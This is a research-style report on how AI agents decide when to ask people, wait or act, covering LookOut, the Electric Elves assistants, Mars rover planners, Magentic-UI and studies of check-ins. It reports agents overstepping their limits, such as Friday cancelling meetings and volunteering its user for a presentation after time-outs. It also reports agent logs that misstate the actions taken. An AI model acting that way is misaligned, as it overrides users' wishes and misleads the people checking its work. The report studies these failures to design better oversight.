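Asking is worth less than acting if the user wants the appointment, because they have to answer a question first, but worth more if they don't, because saying no takes less effort than deleting an appointment. Doing nothing still has some value when the user wants the appointment, because they can open the calendar themselves.

Asking and doing nothing are equally good when 0.6 + 0.2p = 1 − 0.8p, which gives p = 0.4. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.6 + 0.2p = p, which gives p = 0.75. The assistant should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.4, ask when it is between 0.4 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75. If it couldn't ask, it would switch from doing nothing to acting at about 0.56.

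Questions bother busy people more. If being busy lowers both values of asking by 0.1, the range of probabilities in which asking is best shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.625. If it lowers them by more than about 0.16, asking is never best. But a busy person may also be more annoyed by an unwanted appointment, and Horvitz notes that this raises the threshold for acting. If the value of an unwanted action falls from 0 to −0.2 and both values of asking fall by 0.1, asking is best between 0.5 and 0.7. A rushed user also loses more when the assistant fails to help. If doing nothing when the user wants help is worth 0 instead of 0.2, and the other values stay as in the original example, the assistant should start asking at 0.33.

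LookOut's users could set the values or choose the two thresholds directly. Either way, the method depends on a good estimate of p. If the assistant estimates p at 0.9 when users want the action only 60% of the time, it acts and gets an average value of 0.6, when asking would have given 0.72. Horvitz describes the design but doesn't report whether it saved users time.

LookOut could also do part of the job. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user finish, so a wrong guess did little harm. Agents that write code can do something similar by preparing a change for a person to inspect without putting it into use.

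Horvitz also studied when LookOut should offer help. People spent more time reading long messages before they opened the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those. If the user ignored its question, it waited for a time that depended on p, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. LookOut's calculation covers one question at a time, but an agent on a long task may need a schedule of many check-ins.

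### What interruptions cost people

The example's values for asking are guesses, but researchers have measured some of the effects of interruptions. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, interrupted 16 students while they edited a document, summarised a video or searched the web. A news story filled the screen, and the student had to pick a headline for it before continuing.

Adamczyk and Bailey had first identified good and bad moments to interrupt by asking 25 people to watch recordings of the tasks and mark where each step ended. The students found interruptions at clear breaks between steps, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, 56% less annoying than interruptions in the middle of a step and 43% less annoying than interruptions at random moments.

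Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, chose when to interrupt people based on mental effort, which they had estimated in earlier work from pupil size. They interrupted 12 people during similar tasks and timed how long each took to resume.

| Moment of interruption | Time to resume | Annoyance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mental effort | 2.1 seconds | 1.69 |
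| Highest mental effort | 6.7 seconds | 2.07 |
| Random | 5.7 seconds | 2.35 |
| No interruption | – | 1.26 |

People resumed significantly faster after interruptions at low-effort moments. The differences in annoyance between the three kinds of moment narrowly missed statistical significance. People also rated interruptions at random moments as slightly more annoying than those at the supposedly worst moments, so mental effort may predict annoyance less well than it predicts the time to resume.

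A good moment to interrupt was usually only a few seconds away. An agent with hours of work ahead loses almost no time by waiting for the person to finish a sentence before asking a question, but it needs some way to detect the break. In both experiments, a researcher watched the person's screen and sent each interruption by hand.

Software can do some of this watching. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes a program that follows a person's activity and holds notifications until a break. For a programmer, a small break might be switching from editing code to testing it, and a large one might be leaving the code to put on some music. An earlier paper by the same authors, *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007), tested models for detecting such breaks. The models found breaks reasonably well but had trouble telling large ones from small ones. Even so, people were less frustrated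 and reacted faster when notifications arrived at breaks than when they arrived immediately.

An interruption can take up much more time than the four or five seconds saved, because people at work often don't go straight back to what they were doing. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, recorded 27 Microsoft employees' computer use for two weeks, 2,267 hours in total. After turning to an e-mail alert, people took about nine and a half minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left. Those who had responded to the alert within 15 seconds then took another 16 and a half minutes to resume their earlier work. After 27% of e-mail and instant-message alerts, people took more than two hours to return to the window they had been using.

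The alert probably didn't cause all of that delay. People who opened their e-mail later, apparently when it suited them, took almost as long to resume work, just under 16 minutes. People may therefore spend much of that time on other messages and tasks they find after switching programs. If so, an agent could reduce the disruption by putting its question where the person is already working, with enough information to answer it there.

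*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) reports an experiment in which people finished interrupted tasks faster than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. But they reported more stress, frustration and time pressure, so measuring only time would have made the interruptions look beneficial. Iqbal and Bailey, however, cite experiments by Bailey and Konstan in which interruptions made tasks take up to 27% longer and caused up to twice as many errors. The effect on speed probably depends on whether people can rush the work.

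The context of the interruption made no difference in Mark and colleagues' experiment, so an agent's question may be stressful even when it concerns the person's own project. *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity* tested interruptions around phone calls and text messages in everyday life. How soon people dealt with the interrupting task, and whether they completed it, depended partly on how demanding the task was and how well it suited the situation. LookOut's calculation should therefore give a yes-or-no question a different value from a request to review forty files, even if they arrive at the same moment.

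### Colleagues waiting in the meeting room

LookOut's calculation also assumes that the user answers. Suppose half the questions in the example go unanswered, and the assistant does nothing in those cases. When the user wants the action, asking is worth only 0.5 on average, because half the time the user gets no help. No value of p then makes asking the best choice. By this report's own calculation, people have to answer at least 53% of the questions before asking is ever the best choice.

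LookOut could give up on an unanswered question because its user could start it by hand at any time, and nobody else was waiting. For the Electric Elves, giving up was not harmless. These assistants ran around the clock for ten people from June to December 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings, according to *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002). Each person had an assistant called Friday, which tracked its user's location, partly through a handheld computer with a GPS receiver, and told the other assistants if the user was going to be late.

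Friday's hardest and most frequent decision was whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. If Friday wrongly told the others to expect its user, they sat waiting, but delaying the meeting unnecessarily disrupted everyone's schedule. Friday could ask the user, who usually knew the answer but might not see the question.

The researchers first had Friday learn a rule from examples. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. When the rules told Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted on its own. This helped at first, but once Friday was running all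 day, several things went badly wrong:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- After another time-out, Tambe's Friday volunteered its user for a presentation that Tambe didn't want to give.

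If Friday had too little information to cancel a meeting at 2:55, it had hardly any more at 3:00 after the user hadn't replied. The limit also ignored how long people took to reply. On average, they answered in five minutes at their desks, in an hour on a handheld computer, and in two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. If someone takes an hour on average, and is equally likely to reply in each minute until they do, only 8% of their replies arrive within five minutes.

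### Ask, wait, buy time, act

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a strategy, a sequence of steps that the agent follows until someone makes the decision. They write H(5)A for "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". A D step changes the deadline, for example by delaying the meeting by 15 minutes. In the strategy HDHA, Friday asks, delays the meeting, gives the user another chance to answer, and then decides.

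To compare strategies, they need the quality of the user's and Friday's decisions, the chance of a reply at each moment, the cost of waiting, and the cost and benefit of moving the deadline. For a strategy that asks and then acts at time T, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ r(t) × (Q_user − W(t)) dt + (chance of no reply by T) × (Q_agent − W(T))

Here r(t) describes how likely a reply is at time t, W(t) is the total cost of waiting until then, and the two Qs are the values of the decisions. The first part covers replies that arrive in time and the second covers silence. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives a rule for how long to wait. Friday should keep waiting while

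chance of a reply in the next minute × (Q_user − Q_agent) > cost of waiting another minute

Suppose the user's decision is worth 20 points more than Friday's, and the user replies in five minutes on average. The chance of a reply is about one in five each minute, so waiting another minute gains about 4 points on average. If the first minute of waiting loses 1 point, the second 2, and so on, Friday should act after about four minutes. If the user takes an hour on average, waiting a minute gains only a third of a point, so Friday should decide immediately, or ask well before the meeting, when nobody is waiting yet.

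A time limit on waiting never helps if each minute of delay does the same harm and is equally likely to bring a reply. Friday then faces the same choice after an hour of silence as it did at the start, so it should either decide at once or wait until the person replies. A limit makes sense when delay becomes more harmful or a reply becomes less likely over time.

If the agent doesn't know whether the user has seen its question, a reply becomes less likely the longer it waits. Suppose the user is equally likely to be at their desk, where they take five minutes on average to reply, or away, where they won't reply at all. After ten minutes without an answer, the chance that they are at their desk has fallen from 50% to 12%, and the chance of a reply in the next minute has fallen from about 10% to about 2%. The agent should therefore give up sooner than it would if it knew the user was at their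 desk.

Moving the deadline helps most when replies are neither very quick nor very rare, since extra time makes no difference if the user is about to answer or never will. Scerri and colleagues calculated the following values, rounded here, for a small meeting in which the user actively participated and a large one in which the user mostly listened.

| Meeting and user's location | Decide alone | Ask and wait forever | Ask, then decide | Ask, delay, then decide |
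|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 15 | −277 | 42 | 42 |
| Small, away from the department | 15 | −60 million | 31 | 28 |
| Large, in the office | 15 | −7 trillion | 31 | 31 |
| Large, away from the department | 15 | −200 quadrillion | 15 | 8 |

The enormous losses come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so their exact size means little. The other, more informative columns show that asking helped a great deal when the user was in the office but added nothing when the user was away from a large meeting.

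### A best action for every situation

Users moved around while Friday waited, so the best strategy could change partway through. Scerri and colleagues handled this with a Markov decision process, a model in which each action has known probabilities of leading to other states and known rewards or penalties. Each state combined the time, the user's location, the meeting's status, any earlier delays and whether the user had replied. Each meeting had 2,800 states.

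In each state, Friday could ask, wait, delay or cancel the meeting, or announce that the user would or wouldn't attend. It received a reward if the meeting took place, a further reward if its user attended, and penalties for keeping people waiting, moving the meeting and sending messages. An algorithm calculated the best action for every state in advance, allowing for what might happen later. Under one resulting policy, Friday asked the user, waited if no answer came, and delayed the meeting by 15 minutes if it reached a certain later state without a reply. The model effectively ruled out a fourth delay, so Friday could no longer put off a meeting 50 times.

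Friday asked most often when the penalty for moving a meeting was moderate, because the right choice was less certain then. When the penalty was low, Friday could delay the meeting without asking because a mistake hardly mattered. When the penalty was high, leaving the meeting alone was fairly certain to be right. A designer who makes an agent ask more as the stakes rise would miss this pattern, though it depends on the agent having a safe option when the penalty is high.

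Users could also overrule the calculation. Some barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to ask in situations where they knew they would answer, such as when they were in their office at meeting time.

After the change, Friday never repeated the serious mistakes. Its remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. For most users, Friday made at least half of the meeting delays on its own. The group also sent very few e-mails about late meetings. But Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe were all among the users, and they compared the new system only with the earlier version that had failed. A simple rule with sensible penalties for cancelling might also have avoided the worst mistakes. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

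A simple rule did work for one decision. Friday also ran auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and had to decide when to stop taking bids. The harm from waiting and the pattern of bids changed little from one auction to the next. The researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that asked the human leader and then decided. Auctions could last for days, and in a replay of three of them, the two versions closed the bidding within hours of each other. The more elaborate calculation is therefore most useful when reply times and the harm from waiting vary a lot.

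Strategies with several handovers may be useful outside one office. Scerri and colleagues generated random problems with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, and in 70% of them the best strategy had more than one handover. In all of these problems the penalty for waiting rose exponentially, which favours taking a decision back from someone who doesn't answer. When the penalty rose very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and wait.

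The project began as a study of how software agents coordinate with each other. According to *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (2008), once people were using the software, unexpected questions came up about when the assistants should act alone, what they should keep private and which social norms they should follow.

### When the approval arrives too late

Today's software agents may wait much longer than Friday did. The stock-ordering agent in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* waits two days for a manager to approve a price, and its messages may arrive late, twice or not at all. Like Friday, it can't tell from silence alone whether the manager is undecided or never saw the request.

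Some companies sell software that lets an agent survive such a wait. Restate's *Why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution* calls for an agent that can pause for a month without using computing resources, and whose timers stay accurate after a restart. Software from Akka, another supplier, sets a deadline when an agent pauses for approval. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to more people or expires, and the system records the outcome.

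Passing the request to someone else is one of Scerri and colleagues' handovers. Letting the request expire is safer than having the agent approve it, but can still do harm. The factory may run out of parts if the stock order expires, for example. A designer has to choose the default for each action, because five minutes without a reply should not have the same result for ordering lunch as for cancelling a meeting.

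A late answer can also be wrong by the time it arrives. Scerri and colleagues assumed that any answer the assistant Friday received was correct, which was reasonable when people were replying about a meeting that afternoon. After two days, the manager may be approving a price that the supplier no longer offers. If the agent asks again whenever the price changes, it may never get an approval for the current price.

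Suppose each approval takes two days and the price changes at random, once every four days on average. By this report's calculation, 61% of approvals are still valid when they arrive, so the agent needs about 1.6 requests per order. If the price changes once a day on average, only 14% are still valid. The agent then needs more than seven requests and about 15 days per order, and the manager has to answer the same question each time.

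The agent could ask the supplier to hold the price for three days, much as Friday could delay a meeting. It could also ask the manager to approve any price up to a limit. If one price change in ten pushes the price above the limit, 82% of approvals are still valid after two days when the price changes daily. A higher limit means fewer repeat requests but gives the manager less control over what the company pays.

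The request should also state the facts the approval depends on, so that the agent can check them again just before it acts. Suppose the billing agent asks at night for permission to delete the old card tokens and reports that every card has reached the new provider. If a customer adds a card through the old provider before the engineer approves the request in the morning, that report is no longer true. The agent should transfer the new card and repeat the count before it deletes anything.

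## Mars rovers and Magentic-UI: plans made jointly by people and software

LookOut and Friday worked out what to do and then decided whether to ask about it. A person can also get involved earlier, while the software is still planning. In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a program build a plan together, and either can add or change steps. If they settle most questions before the work starts, fewer should come up when the person is busy or asleep. NASA had a strong reason to plan this way for its Mars rovers, because its teams could send a rover new instructions only about once a day.

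### MAPGEN: a new plan for every Martian day

NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on Mars in January 2004 to look for signs of past water. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, describe the program that the team on Earth used to plan the rovers' days. A Martian day, or sol, lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes, and NASA arranged its communications so that each rover could receive new commands every sol. The team wanted the latest data before it started planning, which left 19.5 hours for the following steps:

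1. The team studied data from the previous sol to learn the state of the rover and its surroundings.
2. Scientists requested observations for the next sol. They asked for more than the rover could do, so that none of its time or energy would go to waste.
3. An operator known as the Tactical Activity Planner used MAPGEN to combine these requests with engineering work in a detailed timetable.
4. The operator presented the plan at a meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and, if all went well, approved it with minor changes.
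5. The team turned the plan into low-level commands, checked them and sent them to the rover.

Along with their requests, the scientists entered "daily constraints", the conditions a set of observations had to meet to be scientifically useful. For example, several measurements of atmospheric haze might have to be at least 30 minutes apart. MAPGEN also enforced NASA's flight rules, such as a ban on moving the arm while the rover was driving. When a rule stopped two activities from overlapping, MAPGEN put one first and treated that order as a further constraint.

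MAPGEN kept a range of possible start times for each activity. For example, if image A can start between 10:00 and 12:00, and image B must start at least 30 minutes after A but no later than 12:00, then A must start by 11:30 and B can't start before 10:30. MAPGEN worked out these ranges for the whole plan, so each plan allowed many timetables, and it showed the operator one of them.

### Changing as little as possible

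When an operator dragged an activity to a new time, MAPGEN kept it within its range and then moved other activities only as far as the constraints required. Suppose A is at 10:15 and B at 11:00, and the operator drags A to 11:00. B could now start between 11:30 and 12:00. MAPGEN would move B to 11:30, the allowed time closest to its old one, and leave unrelated activities alone.

To do this, MAPGEN stored a reference schedule with the most recent time of every activity, and looked for the valid schedule closest to it. It updated the reference after each change, so the operator's earlier adjustments survived unless they broke a constraint. Because the reference schedule could break constraints, an operator could enter a rough plan for the day and have MAPGEN find a valid schedule that resembled it.

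Operators wanted small changes because they had to understand the plan, defend it at the meeting and sign off on it. In early tests, they found a plan built entirely by the software too hard to analyse in the time available. MAPGEN kept each new plan close to the last so that a person could follow it, while Black and colleagues' robots did so to stop the arm from lurching.

Operators could also choose how much of the planning to hand over.

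| Operation | What the operator chose | What MAPGEN chose |
|---|---|---|
| Plan everything | Nothing further | Which requests to include, and when |
| Plan selected goals | Which requests to add next | Where they fitted into the existing plan |
| Place selected goals | One activity and a rough time for it | The nearest time that worked |

Operators rarely had MAPGEN plan everything, although the resulting plans included close to the maximum number of observations. These plans tended to have no intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the meeting. They also ignored preferences that nobody could enter. For example, a scientist could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but couldn't tell MAPGEN that noon would be best. Operators usually added a few requests at a time instead. The final plan was similar, but they understood it better, could adjust it along the way, and had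 a complete plan ready at almost any moment.

MAPGEN was much worse at explaining why an activity wouldn't fit in the plan. An explanation could contain hundreds of constraints, and only the software's developers used these explanations when building plans. Bresina and colleagues later found a way to shorten them to about a tenth of their length. Operators also asked to be able to freeze part of a plan and to break a rule temporarily while rearranging the plan, but MAPGEN allowed neither.

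According to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, the team was still using MAPGEN every day after more than two years. That is good evidence that operators found it useful, but Bresina and colleagues don't compare it with planning by hand, so it is unclear how much extra science it produced.

Language-model agents could use something like least-change repair. Erdogan and colleagues' planner rewrites the rest of its plan after every step, so a person who had approved the first version would have to read each new one to find out whether anything important had changed. The harness could highlight the differences, but if the model reworded every step, the whole plan would look new. It would help if the model edited only the steps that need to change and left the others word for word.

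### What Perseverance decides between messages

Engineers could check in with a rover only about once a day, but they could change how much it decided in between. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, at first followed fixed instructions that set the time of every activity, nap and period of heating (Parjan and Gaines, *In OBP We Trust*, 2024). Planners couldn't predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold the motors would be, so they left generous margins. On Curiosity, an earlier rover that worked the same way, activities took 28% less time than allotted on average, and the rover couldn't use the time left over.

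In October 2023, Perseverance switched to an onboard planner. People now send it a list of activities, each with a priority, conditions and a time window, and the rover makes its own timetable. It can start the next activity early if a drive ends early, or heat its motors for longer and start late if they are colder than expected. When events differ more from the timetable, it makes a new one.

In *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2025) lists the triggers for a new timetable, including the rover waking up, an activity failing, and an activity ending much earlier or later than expected. The rover also makes a new timetable about once an hour while it is awake.

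The planner takes the activities in order of priority, puts each one where it fits and never goes back to try a different arrangement. This method can miss a better timetable, but it suits a 133 MHz processor that also runs other tasks. Because computing a timetable takes time, the planner leaves a short "commit window" in which it can't schedule anything new to start. Engineers developed a way to adjust the window's length to the expected computing time, then decided the gain didn't justify the extra code and testing.

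By 25 September 2025, the rover had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols and run its scheduler 10,688 times. People therefore supplied a plan about every 1.7 sols, and the rover rescheduled about 28 times per plan. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) likewise gives an average of 16 revisions a day. An agent can evidently replan far more often than it checks in, provided people have agreed in advance what it may change.

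On Perseverance, much of that agreement consists of conditions attached to activities. Operators can require a drive to finish before the rover photographs its new surroundings. If they want the photographs even when the drive drops out of the schedule, they can instead require only that the drive has finished or was never scheduled. People also mark zones in advance that the rover must avoid. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that Perseverance has covered about three-quarters of its 42 kilometres in a mode that steers around obstacles by itself but stays out of these zones.

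Operators can also give the rover a list of optional activities to do if it has resources to spare. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of these went ahead, adding about 7.7% to the rover's other activities. A similar list would suit the billing agent, which could write extra tests while it waited for an answer about the card tokens.

The onboard planner has had few problems in flight, and none has forced the team to return to fixed instructions. But NASA had prepared more thoroughly than most companies would before letting an agent edit their billing code. Testers found and resolved 57 anomalies before the first release, and more than 150 staff took a training course.

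Sometimes a rover stopped because it lacked one piece of information. Small errors in Perseverance's estimate of its position add up during a drive and can reach 35 metres. As JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) explains, the rover might then end a drive early because it could be too close to dangerous ground. It sent a panorama to Earth, where specialists matched it to pictures from orbit and told the rover where it was, which could take a day or more. (JPL, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, runs the rover for NASA.)

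In February 2026, the rover started doing this matching itself. The calculation takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimetres. In tests on data from 264 earlier stops, it found the right place every time. Giving an agent access to the answer can therefore remove one type of check-in. The billing agent, for example, might not have needed to ask about Friday if it could have read the company's contracts.

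Most of the unexpected events the onboard planner has to handle are changes in known quantities, such as a duration, a temperature or a battery level. Engineers know roughly how far each can vary, so they can allow for the variation with a time window or an energy limit. Setting limits in advance is much harder for problems of an unknown kind, such as the billing agent's trouble with the card tokens.

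### A language model plans two drives

People normally choose a rover's route by marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For Perseverance's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, Anthropic's Claude chose the waypoints instead. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says the model used images from orbit and data on slopes to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. The rover drove 210 metres the first day and 246 metres the second.

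Claude planned the Mars rover's route on Earth before the drives, and people checked the plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the model built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work. Engineers then ran the commands through the simulator they use for every drive, which models more than 500,000 variables.

The reviewers made only minor changes to Claude's route. One was at a narrow corridor, where pictures taken from the ground showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. Claude hadn't seen those pictures. Reviewers can have information the planner lacks, which is a good reason to have people look at a plan even when the planner is skilled.

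The engineers estimate that planning with Claude will halve the time they spend on routes. This estimate is based on two drives and depends on review staying quick. If reviewers had to replan the whole route to trust it, they would save little time.

### Magentic-UI: editing the plan before the run

On Earth, an agent can usually reach its user within seconds, so its designers have to decide when it should do so. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft Research prototype that lets people take part before, during and after a task. A lead program, the Orchestrator, divides the work among agents that browse the web, write code and handle files, and it can also assign steps to the user.

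In one of their examples, an employee wants to book a shuttle to work:

1. The Orchestrator asks a question if it finds the request unclear.
2. It writes a plan as a list of ordinary sentences. The employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up point, then presses a button to accept the plan. The agents can't start before that.
3. While the agents work, the employee can pause them and take over the browser, perhaps to choose a different seat.
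4. The agents bring the employee in to enter payment details and to approve the booking.
5. The employee checks the result by looking through the agents' actions or asking about them.

Mozannar and colleagues expect planning together to save effort later, because the user might notice a misunderstanding or know something the agent doesn't. If the task is to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, a reasonable plan would be to search Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger can change that step in a few seconds. Fixing the mistake after the agent has ordered the wrong charger would take much longer.

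Writing the plan in ordinary sentences makes it easy to read and edit, but they can't express complicated instructions as precisely as a computer program could. People can also accept a plan without reading it, a problem that comes up again with Claude Code's approval prompts.

Once work is under way, the agent is meant to interrupt the user as little as possible. The Orchestrator may ask for help or clarification only after the other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues chose this rule through informal testing. They note that it is hard to optimise because nobody has a reliable record of the right moments to interrupt.

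Asking only after a failure keeps questions rare, but it has the same weakness as replanning only on errors. The agent will ask about a substitute if a shop is out of the right charger, but not if it finds one that looks right and doesn't fit, because nothing has failed. Horvitz's calculation would in principle handle this better, but only if the agent's probability estimate reflected its doubt about the fit.

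Mozannar and colleagues suggest tuning the rule with simulated users, which are programs that play the person's part. They ran such tests on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, and also studied real users. Simulations can show whether help improves the answers. But a simulated user is always available and isn't distracted by questions, so tuning on accuracy alone would probably make the agent ask too often.

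### Cocoa: steps for the agent and steps for the person

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cocoa* that a plan agreed at the start often has to change once the first results come in. Their system is for scientific researchers and works inside a document. The agent proposes a plan, and the researcher edits it and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. The researcher can run one step, correct its output and then change the later steps. In a literature review, for example, the researcher might add papers that the agent missed before it summarises the collection.

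Assigning a step to a person schedules a check-in. The researcher knows from the start what they will have to do and roughly when, which is harder with an agent that may ask at any moment. But the agent has to wait at that step even if it could have done the step alone, and the plan can't contain a step for a problem that nobody foresaw. Magentic-UI can hand over a step in the middle of a run, and Mozannar and colleagues count this as an advantage over Cocoa.

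In a laboratory study, 16 researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat-based assistant and about as easy to use. Seven others used it in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps explicitly between themselves and the software. Both groups were small, and everyone was present and willing to take part, so the results are weak evidence about people who hand over a job in order to do something else.

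Feng and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which involving users during execution significantly improved the agents' performance but put a heavy mental load on the users.

### The check-ins people ask for

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what people want when a project lasts for months. They asked 16 professionals experienced with AI to choose a project and write two sets of instructions, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system. Each set took 20 minutes. The researchers then interviewed the participants, but no agent carried out any of the projects.

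The instructions for the AI were about twice as long, at 346 words on average compared with 175. Colleagues got a goal and room to explore, while the AI got detailed steps, sources and output formats. About half of the participants also wrote rules for when the AI had to stop or report:

- A designer wanted a daily update on what the AI had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next, with an immediate message whenever it was uncertain.
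- A researcher planning a literature review wanted to approve the search criteria before the AI began searching.
- An engineer wanted a shared document, updated every 24 hours, with findings and recordings of prototypes.

One participant's instructions for a colleague, by contrast, simply suggested checking in at a meeting in two weeks.

The participants expected an AI to pick a direction and carry on without questioning it. The designer compared long waits for results to "sending instructions to a Mars rover", where you learn too late that you pressed the wrong button. Several participants also wanted check-ins to slow the AI down so they could keep up. This reason for a check-in is unusual because it applies even when the agent is making no mistakes.

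They didn't want constant supervision, though. Petridis and colleagues conclude that check-ins should be infrequent, take little effort, and come at milestones or when the agent runs into an ambiguity. They also suggest that an agent could prepare for the person's decision while it waits. For example, if it isn't sure whether a literature review should include unpublished papers, it could draft the review both ways.

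The participants described what they wanted, and they may behave differently once the daily reports start arriving. They all worked at one institution, most were technical, and they were told to imagine models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5. People who use today's models may trust them with looser instructions. The study also can't show how the rules would change during a project, because no participant went beyond the first document.

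When an agent checks in less often, people have more to read each time. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents for long tasks. All of them had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. Four of their own estimates follow.

| Participant's field | Typical agent run | Time spent making sense of it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and neuroscience | 5–30 minutes | 30 minutes–1 hour |
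| Language processing | 30 minutes–4 hours | 1–2 hours |
| AI for science | 1–8 hours | 1–2 hours |
| Computational neuroscience | 4 to more than 19 hours | More than 2 hours |

The time people spend reading seems to grow more slowly than the agent's running time, so longer runs may take less human attention per hour of agent work. But these are rough estimates from people doing different kinds of research, and someone who spends two hours reading about a 19-hour run may be missing more.

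Suh and colleagues' system, Atlas, shows the agent's decisions as a branching tree that includes the options it rejected. In a comparison with an ordinary chat workspace, 14 researchers reported that Atlas made decisions clearer and that reviewing took much less work. Making check-ins easier could therefore matter as much as choosing how many to have.

### How much to settle at the start

There is a strong case for settling questions early when the person can see the problem in the plan, because nothing needs undoing yet and the person is already thinking about the task. But a plan shows only some of the agent's assumptions. Suppose a job rests on ten independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 65%. A careful review of the plan that settles six of them is well worth doing, but it still leaves a 34% chance that at least one of the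 other four is wrong and causes trouble later.

In the billing job, the person could have read and accepted the plan's step for carrying over saved cards, because it looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know how the old provider stores card numbers.

Petridis and colleagues propose a "test run" for this kind of gap. The agent first takes a miniature version of the project through every step, so that obstacles appear while they are still easy to deal with. The billing agent could have tried to move one test customer from the old provider to the new one. It might have found the problem with the tokens by half past six and reached the person before they left, and the person would have mentioned the contract that ends on Friday. Petridis and colleagues haven't built or tested the idea. It needs a task that the agent can try on a small scale without doing harm, and a simple job may not justify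 the extra time.

Even a good test run won't reveal every gap in a plan. Some gaps open only after the work has begun, as when a colleague rewrites the refund code overnight. Others stay hidden until the agent reaches a particular file or case, as in the tasks of the benchmark HiL-Bench. To handle both kinds, the person can agree limits with the agent at the start, much as NASA's operators do. They might let the agent reorder the remaining steps and adapt to other people's changes, but require it to ask before it deletes any card data or takes on a second set of fees.

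## Scheduling confirmations to save the user's time

An agent can stay within agreed limits and still get the work wrong. The later someone notices, the more the agent has to redo, but checking every step may save the person little time over doing the job alone. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this trade-off as a scheduling problem. They use how often each step fails and how long people take to check and repair the work to calculate when the agent should stop for confirmation.

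### What people do when an agent makes a mistake

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three existing agents: Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. The five tasks were planning a trip, filling an online cart with pizza ingredients, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and cooking in the video game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task and checked the other four only after the agent had finished.

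Most of them dealt with mistakes in the same sequence:

1. Confirm: they compared the final screenshot with the result they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it looked wrong, they went back to the beginning and read forward to the first wrong step.
3. Correct: they told the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated the work from there.

All 40 trials included a confirmation; 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction. Among the exceptions, two experienced Overcooked players skipped straight to the key moments of the game, and in two of the invoice trials people fixed the spreadsheet themselves because the errors were small.

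The most common mistake was a mismatch between the agent's log and what the agent had done. In one booking, the log recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected, so anyone who read only the log would have missed the error.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. They could take over from the agent at any time, but six of them still didn't know when to look. To catch a mistake as it happened, they would have had to watch the whole run.

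### Working backwards from the last step

In the scheduling model, a task has N steps, and step i succeeds with probability pᵢ. Once a step fails, every step after it counts as wrong until a person finds the error. At each check, the person either confirms the work so far or goes back to the last confirmed step and reads forward from there.

Let V(i) be the expected time still to come once the person has confirmed everything up to step i, assuming the best schedule from then on. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time is

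T(i, j) = time to confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + the sum, over each step m from i+1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [time to diagnose steps i+1 to m + time to redo steps m to j + V(m−1)]

V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible next checks j. The last term is V(m−1) because the agent may get the redone steps wrong again, so only the steps before the error count as confirmed. The full equation also includes the time to explain each correction. Zhou and colleagues leave that time out when choosing a schedule, since the person has to correct every error no matter when they find it.

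No work remains after the final confirmation, so the calculation can run backwards from there. In the paper's example, five steps have success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

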